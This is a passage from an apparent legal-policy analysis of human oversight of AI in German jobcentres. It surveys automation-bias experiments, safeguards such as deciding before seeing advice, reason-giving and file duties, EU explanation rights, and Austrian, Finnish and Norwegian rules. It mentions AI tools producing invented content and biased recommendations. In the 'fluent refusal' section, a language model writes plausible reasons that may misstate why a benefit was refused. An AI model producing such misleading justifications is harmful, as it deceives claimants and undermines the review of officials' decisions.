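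There is also evidence that officials can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a program to show wrong risk scores for some families. The call workers who decided which reports to investigate were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, such as the caller's account and earlier records.

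The main difference from the eight-second refusal is probably that the call workers had a source of knowledge besides the score and used it in their ordinary work. An official who has only the program's summary and recommendation has no basis for contradicting them.

### Accepting the advice that confirms a prejudice

An official can also follow a program's advice selectively. In the second Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied whether the teacher predicted to perform poorly belonged to an ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow the advice when it matched a negative stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

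The experiment with civil servants did not reproduce this. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when discrimination by public authorities was in the news, and the civil servants may have been unusually alert to it. They may also be less prejudiced in such decisions than the public, or more careful in a survey. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

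Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just Like I Thought"*, gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for directing patrols. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of how the system reached its recommendations made no difference to their trust. An experienced officer's intuition may be right, so relying on it is not necessarily prejudice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the fair system made participants' choices less biased by gender, but their personal biases still affected those choices.

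The difference matters for anyone who monitors officials by their override rates. Suppose an official departs from 10 of 100 recommendations on start-up allowances. If all ten were recommendations to grant the allowance to applicants over 50, and he accepted every recommended refusal in that age group, he has used the program to support a view he already held. His override rate would still make him look more attentive than the Polish clerks, and the record would contain the program's apparently neutral reason for each refusal he accepted.

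An official who accepts every AI recommendation needs more time, better information or a reason to check them. Those measures do not help much if the official checks carefully but sees what he expects to see. To detect that bias, the jobcentre would have to compare his decisions across groups of applicants, which only works with enough cases. If he decided on four applicants over 50 in a year, chance could explain almost any pattern.

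A fair AI program can correct unfair officials only if they follow its recommendations when they disagree with them. Human oversight allows officials to reject those recommendations, which limits how far AI can fulfil the common hope of correcting unfairness in public offices.

### Officials who use language models

Most of these experiments used a score or a short recommendation. A language model writes in sentences, and people may find a well-written explanation harder to doubt than a number. The evidence on this is recent and limited.

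In August 2025, the British Department for Business and Trade published an evaluation of a three-month trial in which it gave its staff 1,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on a language model. Of the survey respondents, 22 per cent said they had noticed invented or false content. Many civil servants therefore check at least some of the output, but the survey could not measure how much false content they missed, because people cannot report errors they did not see.

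An American experiment from 2026 came closer to benefit work. The participants were caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. Researchers asked them difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Those without help answered 49 per cent correctly. The others saw suggestions from a chatbot, and the researchers varied how many were right.

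The caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent, when they used a chatbot that was right in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. They would have done much better by copying every answer, so they often rejected good advice. But a wrong suggestion reduced their accuracy by two thirds on easy questions, which they usually answered correctly on their own.

The same people thus trusted the chatbot too little in some cases and too much in others. A warning to be more sceptical would have made them reject more good suggestions, while they would have accepted more bad ones if told how accurate the chatbot was. They needed a way to tell good suggestions from bad, and fluency does not provide one. The experiment also had correct answers, whereas a discretionary decision can have several lawful outcomes, which makes overreliance on the model harder even to define.

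Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how biased recommendations affect people's choices in *No Thoughts Just AI*. In their experiment, 528 people screened job applications with simulated AI systems that imitated the racial preferences found in language models. Participants chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not officials and risked nothing by agreeing. Still, existing prejudices do not easily explain the result, since they did not show in participants' choices without the biased advice.

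Together, the newer experiments are good evidence that automation bias also occurs outside cockpits. They do not show how often a German official would accept a language model's bad reasons for refusing a start-up allowance, so an authority that introduces such a tool would have to measure this itself.

### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies do little to protect anyone. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because there is always an official who could have intervened.

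Green also objects that this shifts responsibility to the official who approves the recommendation. When a recommendation is wrong, the vendor can blame him and the authority can retrain him. The people who bought the system and gave him six minutes per case are less likely to have to explain their decisions.

The official's click on the refused start-up allowance, for example, lets the jobcentre claim that a person decided but leaves the woman no better off. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks it over.

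Rather than leave decisions to machines, Green proposes that an authority first explain why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all and show with empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the authority should need democratic approval before adopting the system.

Article 27 of the AI Act is a small step in this direction because it requires the authority to describe its oversight measures before first using the system. But the authority does not have to test those measures or get approval from parliament or the public. A jobcentre could formally comply by writing that "trained staff review every recommendation".

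His first claim is too strong if it means that human oversight generally fails. The call workers in Allegheny County caught errors, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles often overruled the chatbot, though not always wisely. His second claim still holds. An authority should not be able to justify a poor system by having an official present unless it has evidence that officials in that job, with that workload, find the system's mistakes.

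### What could make the check real

The most direct remedy is to have the official decide before seeing the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They followed wrong advice less often when they had to decide first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it than when they immediately saw it with an explanation.

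The designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An authority that chooses software by staff satisfaction may therefore choose a design that does less to reduce overreliance.

Having officials decide before they see the program's result takes up time the program was supposed to save. It would be absurd for a 19-euro train ticket. For the start-up allowance, a jobcentre could require it in every case the program would refuse, provided the official does not know in advance which cases these are. He would therefore also have to decide some cases the program would approve, which loses some of the time saved. If his first judgement rests on a prejudice, writing it down early may make him more attached to it. Hiding the applicant's name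 and nationality until he has written his note could help when the decision does not depend on them.

Training works best if it shows officials the mistakes their own system makes. They could review 20 closed files in which the program overlooked a hospital letter or counted a repaid loan as income, and learn where in each file the correct information was. This is more useful than a general course on automation bias, which tells officials that programs can be wrong, something they already know.

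Officials also need practice in spotting errors because a good program makes few of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained the object, people missed it in 7 per cent of those pictures. When only one in a hundred did, they missed it in 30 per cent. Reading a benefit file is a different task, but it is plausible that an official who has approved 300 correct recommendations reads the next one less closely.

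A jobcentre can counter this by adding test cases with known mistakes. Suppose it mixes 20 such recommendations with 400 genuine ones, using fictional files so that no claimant is harmed, and officials find six. It then knows that they miss 70 per cent of this kind of mistake, which it could not have learned from the override rate alone. It should tell staff that such tests take place and use the results to improve the procedure, since officials who fear punishment may start to override correct recommendations.

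It is also useful for the jobcentre to have a second official decide a random sample of real cases, without seeing the program's recommendation or the first official's decision, and to compare the outcomes. In discretionary cases, a difference does not prove that either official was wrong. But if the second officials grant 30 of 100 applications for a start-up allowance and the officials using the program grant only 12, the jobcentre has good reason to investigate how the program is affecting its staff's decisions.

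The quality of oversight also depends on what officials have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists who had run the flight experiment found that students made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A jobcentre that measures its officials only by the number of cases they complete holds them accountable for speed, so an official who takes half an hour to find the letter on page 61 lowers his own figures.

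Review only helps if the official has the power to act on what he finds. A jobcentre can give him that power by letting him grant a start-up allowance against the recommendation without a supervisor's approval, and by asking him for reasons whether he agrees or disagrees. It also has to base his caseload on how long a proper review takes, not on how many recommendations the program can produce. If a trial shows that a start-up allowance needs 25 minutes, an official with seven hours for casework can decide 16 a day. The jobcentre may well find that too few, but a higher target would lead officials to click through recommendations in eight seconds again.

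## Reasons, objections and court review

An official who approves a refusal in eight seconds is unlikely to say so in the letter, so the woman who wanted to open a bicycle repair shop has to find out for herself whether anyone considered her case. She can read the reasons, ask for the file and submit an objection. If the objection fails, a judge can question the official, perhaps a year or two later.

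### The duty to give reasons

Section 35 SGB X requires an authority to give the main factual and legal reasons for a written decision. If the decision is discretionary, the reasons must also show the considerations behind the choice. Under Bavaria's general procedure act (*BayVwVfG*), the reasons only "should" show them. Bavaria has therefore opened discretionary decisions to AI under a slightly weaker duty to give reasons than the one that binds jobcentres.

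Stock phrases rarely satisfy the duty to give reasons. On 2 July 2009, in a case about setting off a debt against a benefit (L 10 R 2467/08), the Higher Social Court of Baden-Württemberg held that formulaic wording is often insufficient, and certainly so where several courses of action are possible. The accident insurers' association circulated the ruling (DGUV, 2009). Authorities have sometimes found such demands excessive. In a dispute that reached the Federal Social Court in 1989, one authority complained that it could not be expected to list every conceivable argument without any link to the case (Haufe). That objection is fair, but four sentences about the actual applicant might be enough for a decision on a start-up allowance.

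An authority need not give reasons when it grants what someone applied for. It may also omit them when it issues many similar decisions or uses automatic devices, provided the individual case does not call for reasons. A program that raises 100,000 payments by the same amount fits this exception. The refusal of a discretionary benefit rarely does, because the choice depends on the applicant's circumstances. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that the parallel exception in the VwVfG should be read narrowly, since reasons make automated decisions less opaque, and they cite a commentator who calls that exception "dead law". Anyone who receives a letter without reasons under these exceptions can demand the reasons within a year.

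### The hearing and the file

The hearing duty in section 24 SGB X would not have helped the woman, because it covers decisions that interfere with existing rights, and courts generally do not count the refusal of a new benefit as one. It does protect people whose benefit the jobcentre cuts or reclaims. However, the jobcentre can skip the hearing when it adjusts an income-dependent benefit to changed circumstances, issues many similar decisions or relies entirely on what the person has stated.

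Programs are particularly good at these cases, so when a program adjusts someone's benefits, the law will often not require a hearing first. If wage data show that a man earned 90 euros more in May, the jobcentre can lower his payment without a hearing, although he might have explained that the extra money was a refund of train fares from his employer. Where a hearing is required, the person affected must be able to comment on the decisive facts. If the jobcentre relies on a score, it should arguably disclose the score too, so that the person can comment on it.

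The federal interior ministry has drafted a reform of the VwVfG. Under the draft, authorities could issue fully automated decisions without separate statutory permission, but not if an applicant gives comprehensible reasons for wanting a closer examination, according to Mittelstand-Nachrichten's *Bundesinnenministerium will Genehmigungen nach drei Monaten automatisch erteilen*. The cabinet was due to approve the draft on 2 December 2026. However, the VwVfG does not govern jobcentres, and applicants can ask for a closer examination only if they know that a program would otherwise decide.

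The file is a more promising source. Section 25 SGB X bars access to drafts and directly preparatory work only until the procedure ends, which implies that the file can contain them. After the refusal, the woman can ask to see the program's recommendation and the draft letter if she needs them to defend her rights. But she will find only what the jobcentre has kept, and she may need help to understand it. Few lawyers will compare versions of a draft for the 102 euros they receive for handling an objection under the state's legal advice scheme, a figure Sell quotes from Harald Thomé of the claimants' organisation Tacheles.

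### A fluent refusal, approved unchanged

According to *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen*, the federal digital ministry has explained that generative AI can turn an instruction such as "write a decision" into text. *KI soll Behörden deutlich schneller machen* reports that federal software is already available to help authorities draft decisions in planning and permit procedures, though staff still make the decisions.

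In the woman's case, a program recommends refusal and a language model writes the reasons:

> The jobcentre recognises your training as a bicycle mechanic and your commitment, and has weighed them against the need to use public funds economically. Your café became insolvent four years ago, and your business plan relies on strong sales in winter. After considering all the circumstances, the jobcentre does not expect your business to last and has decided to refuse the allowance.

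The official changes nothing and clicks "approve".

The authority has to give the reasons that actually led to its decision. This letter appears to satisfy section 35, because it mentions facts from her life, addresses arguments on both sides and does not read like a stock phrase. But if the program recommended refusal because her score was below a threshold, and the language model then searched her file for arguments, the insolvency may have had nothing to do with the outcome. The letter would then give a false account of the decision, even if every sentence about her were true.

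She might notice that the letter leaves out her father's illness, which she gave in her application as the cause of the insolvency. She might also know that the shop will be closed in January and February under her plan, so the plan cannot rely on winter sales. An advice centre might have seen the same sentence about winter sales in letters to a florist and a dog groomer.

This does not prove that nobody read the file, because officials also overlook things when they work without software. But she can win without proving it. If the jobcentre ignored her explanation or relied on sales figures that are not in her plan, it misused its discretion, however long the official spent on the case. A draft without such errors is harder to challenge because she cannot tell from the letter how it was produced.

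### What the jobcentre can repair

If the woman objects, the jobcentre can still exercise its discretion. But if the official asks the same model to draft a rejection and approves that unread as well, no person has made either decision, even if both letters are well written.

Under section 41 SGB X, an authority can supply missing reasons, or hold a hearing it omitted, until the end of the last court stage that examines the facts. This can fix a letter that left out the official's considerations, but not a failure to exercise discretion. The jobcentre also cannot correct the refusal as an obvious slip, because section 38 covers typing and arithmetical errors, not errors of discretion.

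Lawyers disagree about how far an authority may add new discretionary considerations during a lawsuit. The procedural code of the general administrative courts lets authorities supplement their considerations, but the Social Courts Act has no equivalent provision. The jobcentre can avoid this uncertainty by replacing the refusal with a new decision that a person has actually considered, which automatically becomes part of the lawsuit.

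If the woman's objection fails only because the jobcentre has since repaired a procedural or formal error, the jobcentre must still reimburse her necessary expenses under section 63 SGB X.

Fluent reasons can also make it harder for her to object late. Under section 41, missing the deadline for objecting is not a person's fault if they missed it because the letter lacked the required reasons. At least on its wording, this rule does not cover a letter with convincing but false reasons. If she finds out after the deadline that nobody considered her application, she can still ask the jobcentre to review the final decision under section 44 SGB X. For a discretionary benefit, however, the jobcentre probably has to withdraw the unlawful refusal only for the future, which is of little use once the landlord has let the workshop to someone else.

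### What a court can review

Because a social court reviews the refusal only for errors of discretion, it does not decide whether the repair shop deserves support. If the court finds an error, it normally sets the refusal aside and orders the jobcentre to decide again, taking account of the court's legal view. The jobcentre may then refuse the woman's application again.

This limited review works reasonably well when officials write their own reasons, because a thoughtless decision tends to produce thin reasons. A language model can write detailed reasons for a decision that no official has thought through, so the judge has to look at how the decision was made. A social court can do this because it investigates the facts itself, and it can demand the file and hear the official as a witness. By then, however, the official may have approved several thousand more letters and may well not remember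 the claimant's.

### Who bears the risk of doubt

The evidence may remain inconclusive, for example if the letter contains sensible reasons, the official remembers nothing and the jobcentre has deleted its logs. In social court proceedings, a party generally bears the risk if a fact that would help it remains unproven. This rule does not settle who bears the risk here, because the unproven fact could be either that the jobcentre failed to exercise discretion, which would help the woman, or that it did exercise discretion, which would help the jobcentre.

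The jobcentre can argue that a letter with considerations specific to the case is sufficient evidence that an official exercised discretion. Otherwise, every claimant could demand proof of what the official was thinking. The jobcentre can also point out that authorities have always signed drafts written by others.

A Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruling of 30 September 2026, 2 AZN 339/26, suggests a limit to this argument, although it concerned a lawyer and not an authority. According to *Arbeitsrecht*, a news report on the case, the lawyer had submitted a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions and misstated the content of others. The brief lacked his usual letterhead, and large parts were bold and underlined. The court held that a lawyer may use a text prepared by others if he checks it and takes full responsibility for it. His signature normally proves that he has done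 so, but here the circumstances clearly indicated otherwise. His later statement that he took full responsibility did not change the court's assessment. The court found that the requirement of representation by a lawyer had not been met, as Albrecht (2026) also reports in *BAG*.

The court did not establish whether the lawyer had used AI, or which program. It was enough that he had evidently not checked the text, and a social court could reason the same way about an official. The analogy is limited, though, because the ruling rests on a rule that parties before the highest labour court must have a lawyer, and because invented judgments are easier to spot than a failure to weigh someone's insolvency. It is uncertain whether any German court has yet ruled on a benefit decision that a language model drafted.

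It is probably fairest to let specific reasons count as evidence of consideration until the claimant points to a concrete sign against it, such as the winter sales or a log entry of eight seconds. Any remaining doubt should then count against the jobcentre, because it chose the software and decided what to record, and because section 39 SGB I gives the claimant a right to a proper exercise of discretion. Otherwise, an authority would benefit from keeping poor records. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer raise a related worry about the SCHUFA judgment, that a program's influence on a decision can be so hard to prove that people end up with less protection.

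### Whether logs belong in the file

German courts hold that the rule of law requires authorities to keep complete and truthful files. In a handwritten file, the initials on a junior clerk's draft show who proposed what. If a program proposed the outcome and the file contains only the final letter, that proposal goes unrecorded.

The prompt, which is the instruction the official gave the language model, can reveal the most about whether he made the decision himself. "Write a refusal; she has no premises and no supplier, so I do not expect the shop to last" suggests that he had already decided and why, whereas "Write the decision" suggests that he left the outcome to the program. The model's output and the later changes are also useful, but an official may leave a draft unchanged because it was right, or make trivial changes because he knows that they are counted. A record of which documents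 he opened, and for how long, would provide some of the missing evidence.

There are good objections to keeping everything. Prompts and drafts duplicate sensitive data about health or debts. Detailed time records also let managers monitor their staff, so staff councils will want a say. And officials have always been allowed to throw away rough notes. This last objection is convincing for an official's own rough wording, but not for a recommendation about a claimant produced by the authority's software, which is closer to an expert's report than to a rough note.

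A jobcentre that refuses a discretionary benefit should therefore keep the recommendation, the prompt, the first draft and the final letter in the file. If the official wrote down his own view before he saw the draft, that note belongs in the file too. The jobcentre could store the time records separately, with restricted access, and delete them once nobody can challenge the decision.

### The right to an explanation

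Article 15(1)(h) GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. The CJEU explained what this means on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not properly explain the result.

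The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation was enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would then weigh her interest in an explanation against the interest in secrecy. National law may not exclude the right to an explanation in all such cases to protect trade secrets.

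The woman could therefore ask whether the program would have recommended the allowance if she had never been insolvent. If the answer is yes, she knows to address the insolvency in her objection. But she has a right to this explanation only if the recommendation counts as an automated decision under the SCHUFA test. If the jobcentre argues that the official decided for himself, it may not have to explain the program, but it has to defend a decision he made in eight seconds. If it concedes that the program determined the outcome, it owes her the explanation and has practically admitted that nobody exercised discretion.

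Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if an official made the decision. It applies when an authority bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. A person who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply if the system is exempt from the high-risk category, as many summary tools will be, or if other EU law already provides such a right.

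It is unclear when Article 86 of the AI Act starts to apply. It is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the 2026 amendment postponed, so it has probably applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, so a jobcentre can argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before then. If its program is already in use by that date and is not significantly changed, the jobcentre could also cite the transitional rule for older systems to try to wait until August 2030. Section 35 SGB X already applies, so for now it is the safer basis for a claimant's demand for an explanation.

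### What the objection figures measure

Jobcentres received 501,667 objections in 2025, 78,310 more than the year before. Of the objections they decided, a little under a third led to a changed decision. The press release *Bürgergeld* by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit also reports that the 300 jobcentres the Bundesagentur runs jointly with local authorities sent out about 21.2 million benefit decisions and received 434,033 objections, about 2.1 for every 100 decisions.

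According to an analysis Sell cites, 51 per cent of successful objections were due to errors or omissions by the administration, while the Agency recorded a wrong application of the law in about 29 per cent of the changed cases. Both figures can be right if the larger one also includes mistakes such as overlooking a payslip.

None of these figures measures how often AI causes officials to make wrong decisions, because they do not separate decisions that officials made with a program from the rest. The most common specific subjects of objections were housing costs, the cancellation and recovery of benefits, and the counting of income or assets. In these areas the law often dictates the outcome, so the totals provide little information about discretion.

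Claimants' use of AI also affects the number of objections and court cases. Sell reports that objections rose by a further 31 per cent from January to July 2026. According to ntv's *Hamburger Jobcenter registrieren mehr Widersprüche* (2026), Hamburg's jobcentres also registered more objections, but the responsible authority said it could not assess how people had written them. ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) reports that urgent proceedings at a social court in northern Germany more than doubled within a year and links them to AI-written applications. Some of this growth may come from people who would previously have accepted a wrong decision because they did not know how to contest it.

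A jobcentre could learn more by recording which kind of program the official used for each decision and comparing how often objections changed similar decisions. This comparison would still miss applicants who did not object because they found a well-written refusal convincing.

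## Austria, the Nordic countries and France

If a program alone refused a claimant's application, a new Austrian rule would let her cancel the decision within two weeks, and an official would have to decide instead. She would not have to give a reason, which would help if she distrusted the refusal but did not know what to object to. In return, Austria lets programs decide more than section 35a VwVfG allows in Germany.

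Other European countries' laws on automated decisions differ in whether they exclude discretionary decisions, who chooses which procedures are suitable, whether a program may learn from data, and whether the person affected can demand a human decision.

### Austria's section 18a

Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act (Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, AVG) has so far required an official to approve every written decision, even those a computer produces by the thousands. A new section 18a drops this requirement for fully automated decisions. The National Council, the lower chamber of parliament, passed it on 23 September 2026, and the Federal Council, which represents the states, approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

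Under the government bill, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, the section takes effect at the end of the day the act is published in the Federal Law Gazette. It is uncertain whether that had happened by December 2026. Once the section is in force, an authority can use it only for matters for which a regulation or another statute allows full automation.

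The government's explanatory notes (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*) rely on a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling. The court held that a valid decision needs neither a signature nor any link to a particular official's thinking. It is enough that the authority named in the decision actually caused it and can exercise a "determining influence" on the program. The German finance committee's view that discretion requires an act of human will would therefore have little support in Austrian constitutional law.

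Section 18a sets four minimum conditions for the determining influence. The authority must be able to trace sufficiently how the system works. A competent or higher authority must have tested the system and documented the test before anyone uses it. The authority must be able to intervene in the process, and it must continuously check that the decisions are lawful. The government expects officials to do this by examining samples. Section 31a SGB X does not expressly require any of these conditions.

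Every automated decision must carry a notice that a program made it. The government also describes an annex summarising the decision in plain language, but it cites a sentence of section 18a that is not in the bill. The citation is probably left over from an earlier version, and a claimant could hardly insist on the annex.

### Whether it covers discretion

Heute took its report that the law extends to discretion from the news site heise. It is correct, although section 18a itself does not mention discretion. Under the bill, a matter only has to be "suitable" for full automation, considering the facts, the legal questions and the state of technology. According to the bill's notes, a certain amount of discretion or a margin of assessment does not rule this out from the start. The government is thinking of simply structured decisions, where an authority can settle in advance, for instance by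 decree, how it will use its discretion in different groups of cases. Programmers then build those groups into the software.

This resembles self-binding, except that Hesse's bill would require a settled practice, while an Austrian authority could write the rule before deciding a single case. Unusual cases are still a difficulty because Section 18a does not expressly require the program to pass them to an official, so the claimant may have to notice the problem and object.

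The government also uses "margin of assessment" more broadly than German lawyers do, to include any latitude that indeterminate legal terms create. Section 35a VwVfG would not exclude a term such as "appropriate" from automation. For Austria, the remark in the notes therefore covers open conditions as well as the choice of outcome, if the matter is simple enough.

### Who chooses, and what a program may learn

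The highest competent authority, usually a ministry, issues a regulation selecting the matters suitable for automation. If it has not done so, the authority that decides the cases can issue its own regulation. Parliament can exclude a matter by statute or permit its automation directly, but it does not have to approve each choice.

Süleyman Zorba of the Greens criticised this in the plenary debate, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). His criticism is reasonable, although German jobcentres need even less permission, since section 31a SGB X covers the whole Social Code without a list. An Austrian authority must also publish on its website which matters it automates, and it may automate only procedures that begin after publication.

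The government distinguishes between fixed-rule programs and machine learning only in the notes. An official, such as the head of the authority, can sometimes simply approve the use of a fixed-rule program, because the programming determines every result in advance. For a learning system, the authority must also be able to trace the training data, and only a documented test can establish with enough certainty that the system follows the law and does not discriminate.

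However, the government concedes that strict traceability would make such systems practically unusable. It therefore considers it sufficient if the authority knows enough to make a well-founded forecast of the system's results. This is a modest standard, because an authority may be able to predict that a model will refuse about 30 of 100 applications but unable to explain why it refused a particular application.

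A system that keeps changing how it produces results while in use must "as a rule" be excluded, and each adaptation needs new approval and another test. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that this limit, too, is in the notes and not in the statute, so some press reports made it sound stricter than it is.

### The eight-second click under Austrian law

The government's notes come closer than any German statute to defining when a decision is no longer made by an official. A decision is fully automated if a program generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out, even if an official started the process by entering data or colleagues later check a sample. If an official comprehensively examines a program's draft and then confirms it by an act of will, the ordinary rule on human approval applies.

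The official who approved the refusal of the start-up allowance after eight seconds fits neither description. He confirmed the draft, but he can hardly have examined it comprehensively. A claimant could argue that the official's click does not count as approval. This matters because the government considers that an automated decision never comes into legal existence unless a regulation or statute permits automation, whereas in Germany such a decision is usually only unlawful. A court may well hesitate to treat a decision as legally nonexistent when an official formally approved it, and the notes do not bind the court.

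### The two-week objection

The objection (Vorstellung) must be in writing and identify the decision, but it need not give reasons. It cancels the decision retroactively, whether or not the decision was lawful, and the authority cannot prevent this. Only an official can then issue a new decision, which the person can challenge in the administrative court.

APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a press release from the office of Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gives the example of Frau M., who thinks her sewer fee is wrong. She objects, the fee notice lapses, and an employee of the authority examines her case. A human has the last word only if the person objects in time, although Pröll's office promises that this is always the case.

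Frau M.'s case is also the most favorable kind for an objection, because she loses nothing when a demand for money lapses. If a program instead awarded a mother 900 euros in social assistance when she should receive 980, her objection would cancel the whole award under the wording of the bill. The new provisions do not protect the 900 euros while she waits for an official's decision, or prevent the official from awarding less. Other rules might allow an advance payment, but a person living on the benefit may still prefer to accept the mistake. In Germany, an objection over the missing 80 euros would leave the award in place.

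Once the time for objecting has passed, the authority can also cancel or change an automated decision on its own initiative, up to two months after issuing it. It does not have to show that the decision was unlawful, but it must interfere with acquired rights as little as possible. The government calls this power an emergency brake for errors that may affect a large number of cases. Zorba objected that the power harms legal certainty. It differs considerably from section 45 SGB X, which protects a benefit claimant's reliance on a decision.

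The Austrian government designed the objection partly to satisfy Article 22 GDPR. It considered relying on the ordinary complaint to the administrative court, but rejected this because the authority can leave the case to the court without deciding again, so the claimant could not insist on a human decision by the authority. The objection provides a safeguard that Germany's section 31a SGB X lacks.

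### Arguments over the Austrian law

The three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, presented section 18a as a tool for routine work. According to APA-OTS, Pröll said in the committee debate that only mass decisions, such as those on uniform funding applications, were suitable and that individual building permits were not meant. Ines Holzegger of NEOS added that many vacant posts in the public service would not be refilled. A week later, Pröll stated in a press release that building permits were "expressly excluded". The bill contains no such exclusion, so the limit depends on how ministries and authorities interpret "suitable".

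The opposition wanted that limit in the statute. Michael Schilchegger of the right-wing FPÖ asked parliament to define the suitable fields itself and said he could imagine a unanimous vote if the government compromised. Agnes Sirkka Prammer of the Greens feared that AI could not judge whether an applicant's statements were plausible, especially now that applicants use AI that invents facts. Veit Dengler, an independent member, objected that the text did not distinguish between machine learning and generative AI. His objection is hard for the government's side to answer, because its supporters mostly described processing existing data, for which fixed rules would be enough, but voted for a text that allows much more.

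According to APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), a press release by the Greens, the first draft let people demand a human decision on their application, but the government removed this right. The consultation draft that Parlament Österreich published did contain alternative versions of section 18a, which makes the claim plausible but doesn't confirm it. This right would have helped the mother with the 900 euros, because she could have had an official decide without first losing an award.

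Expert bodies objected less to automation itself than to the lack of clear limits on it. *Digitalisierung mit Verantwortung*, an open letter by the digital rights organisation epicenter.works, accepts automated decisions in clearly bounded, low-risk, rule-based procedures, but objects that the amendment takes too little account of how differently language models work. In its statement on the draft, epicenter.works also pointed out that Austria had no independent body supervising the administration's use of AI.

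Klagsverband (2026), an association that brings discrimination cases, asked whether the section covers high-risk systems under the AI Act, and thought a general reference to the Act in the notes was not enough. The Austrian bar, ÖRAK, demanded that final responsibility rest with a human and criticised the draft for attributing decisions only to "the authority". That attribution may be enough for a lawsuit, because the claimant knows whom to sue, but inside the authority nobody in particular may feel responsible for a program that a ministry tested and another office bought.

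### Which Austrian benefits it reaches

Section 18a applies wherever the AVG governs the procedure and does not name specific benefit authorities. It therefore covers social assistance from the district authorities and, in principle, unemployment benefit from the public employment service (AMS). Social insurance institutions follow only parts of the AVG when they decide on benefits, so each would have to check whether section 18a is one of those parts. Tax offices pay the family allowance under the Federal Fiscal Code, which has its own rule on computer-generated decisions.

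If a decision is based on health data, as many decisions on disability or fitness for work are, the processing also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. This makes some of the most sensitive benefits harder to automate. A learning system that decides on essential benefits will probably also be high-risk under the AI Act.

### Finland: no automation where a case needs consideration

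In 2019 a Finnish deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration had been issuing automated decisions without a sufficient legal basis. Parliament then passed general rules on automated decisions, which have applied since May 2023. Under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has established in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration.

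The Finnish test is based on the work a case requires, whereas section 35a VwVfG is based on the type of provision. Section 35a can cover a bound decision that depends on a difficult term, but a Finnish authority may not automate such a decision if someone has to weigh the particular facts. A provision with the word "may" does not necessarily prevent automation in Finland if the authority can settle every relevant point beforehand.

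Section 53e also allows a mixed procedure, in which an official assesses the points that require consideration and the program does the rest. An official could decide, for example, that a disabled woman's higher heating costs are reasonable, and the program could then calculate her benefit and issue the decision. This division of labour is attractive because the official spends time only on the question that needs a person. It works only if the authority has identified such questions in advance, because no official will assess the heating costs if the program treats them as a plain number.

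People must write the program's rules, based on the law and the authority's prior consideration. This excludes a model that derives its own decision rules from old cases, although an authority could still use such a model for other work, such as sorting post. The authority must also make a formal decision before it starts using the procedure and record who is responsible for it, which addresses much of the Austrian bar's complaint.

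A person who receives an automated decision must be able to have a human at the authority review it free of charge. The law makes an exception if the decision grants what the person asked for and affects nobody else. Unlike the Austrian objection, the request for review does not automatically cancel the original decision.

### Norway: only if the outcome is beyond doubt

Norway has a special rule for its Labour and Welfare Administration, NAV, which handles most national benefits and helps people find work. Section 4a of the NAV Act allows decisions based solely on automated processing. Such decisions may not rest on discretionary conditions in a statute or regulation unless the outcome is beyond doubt. The person concerned has a right to manual review.

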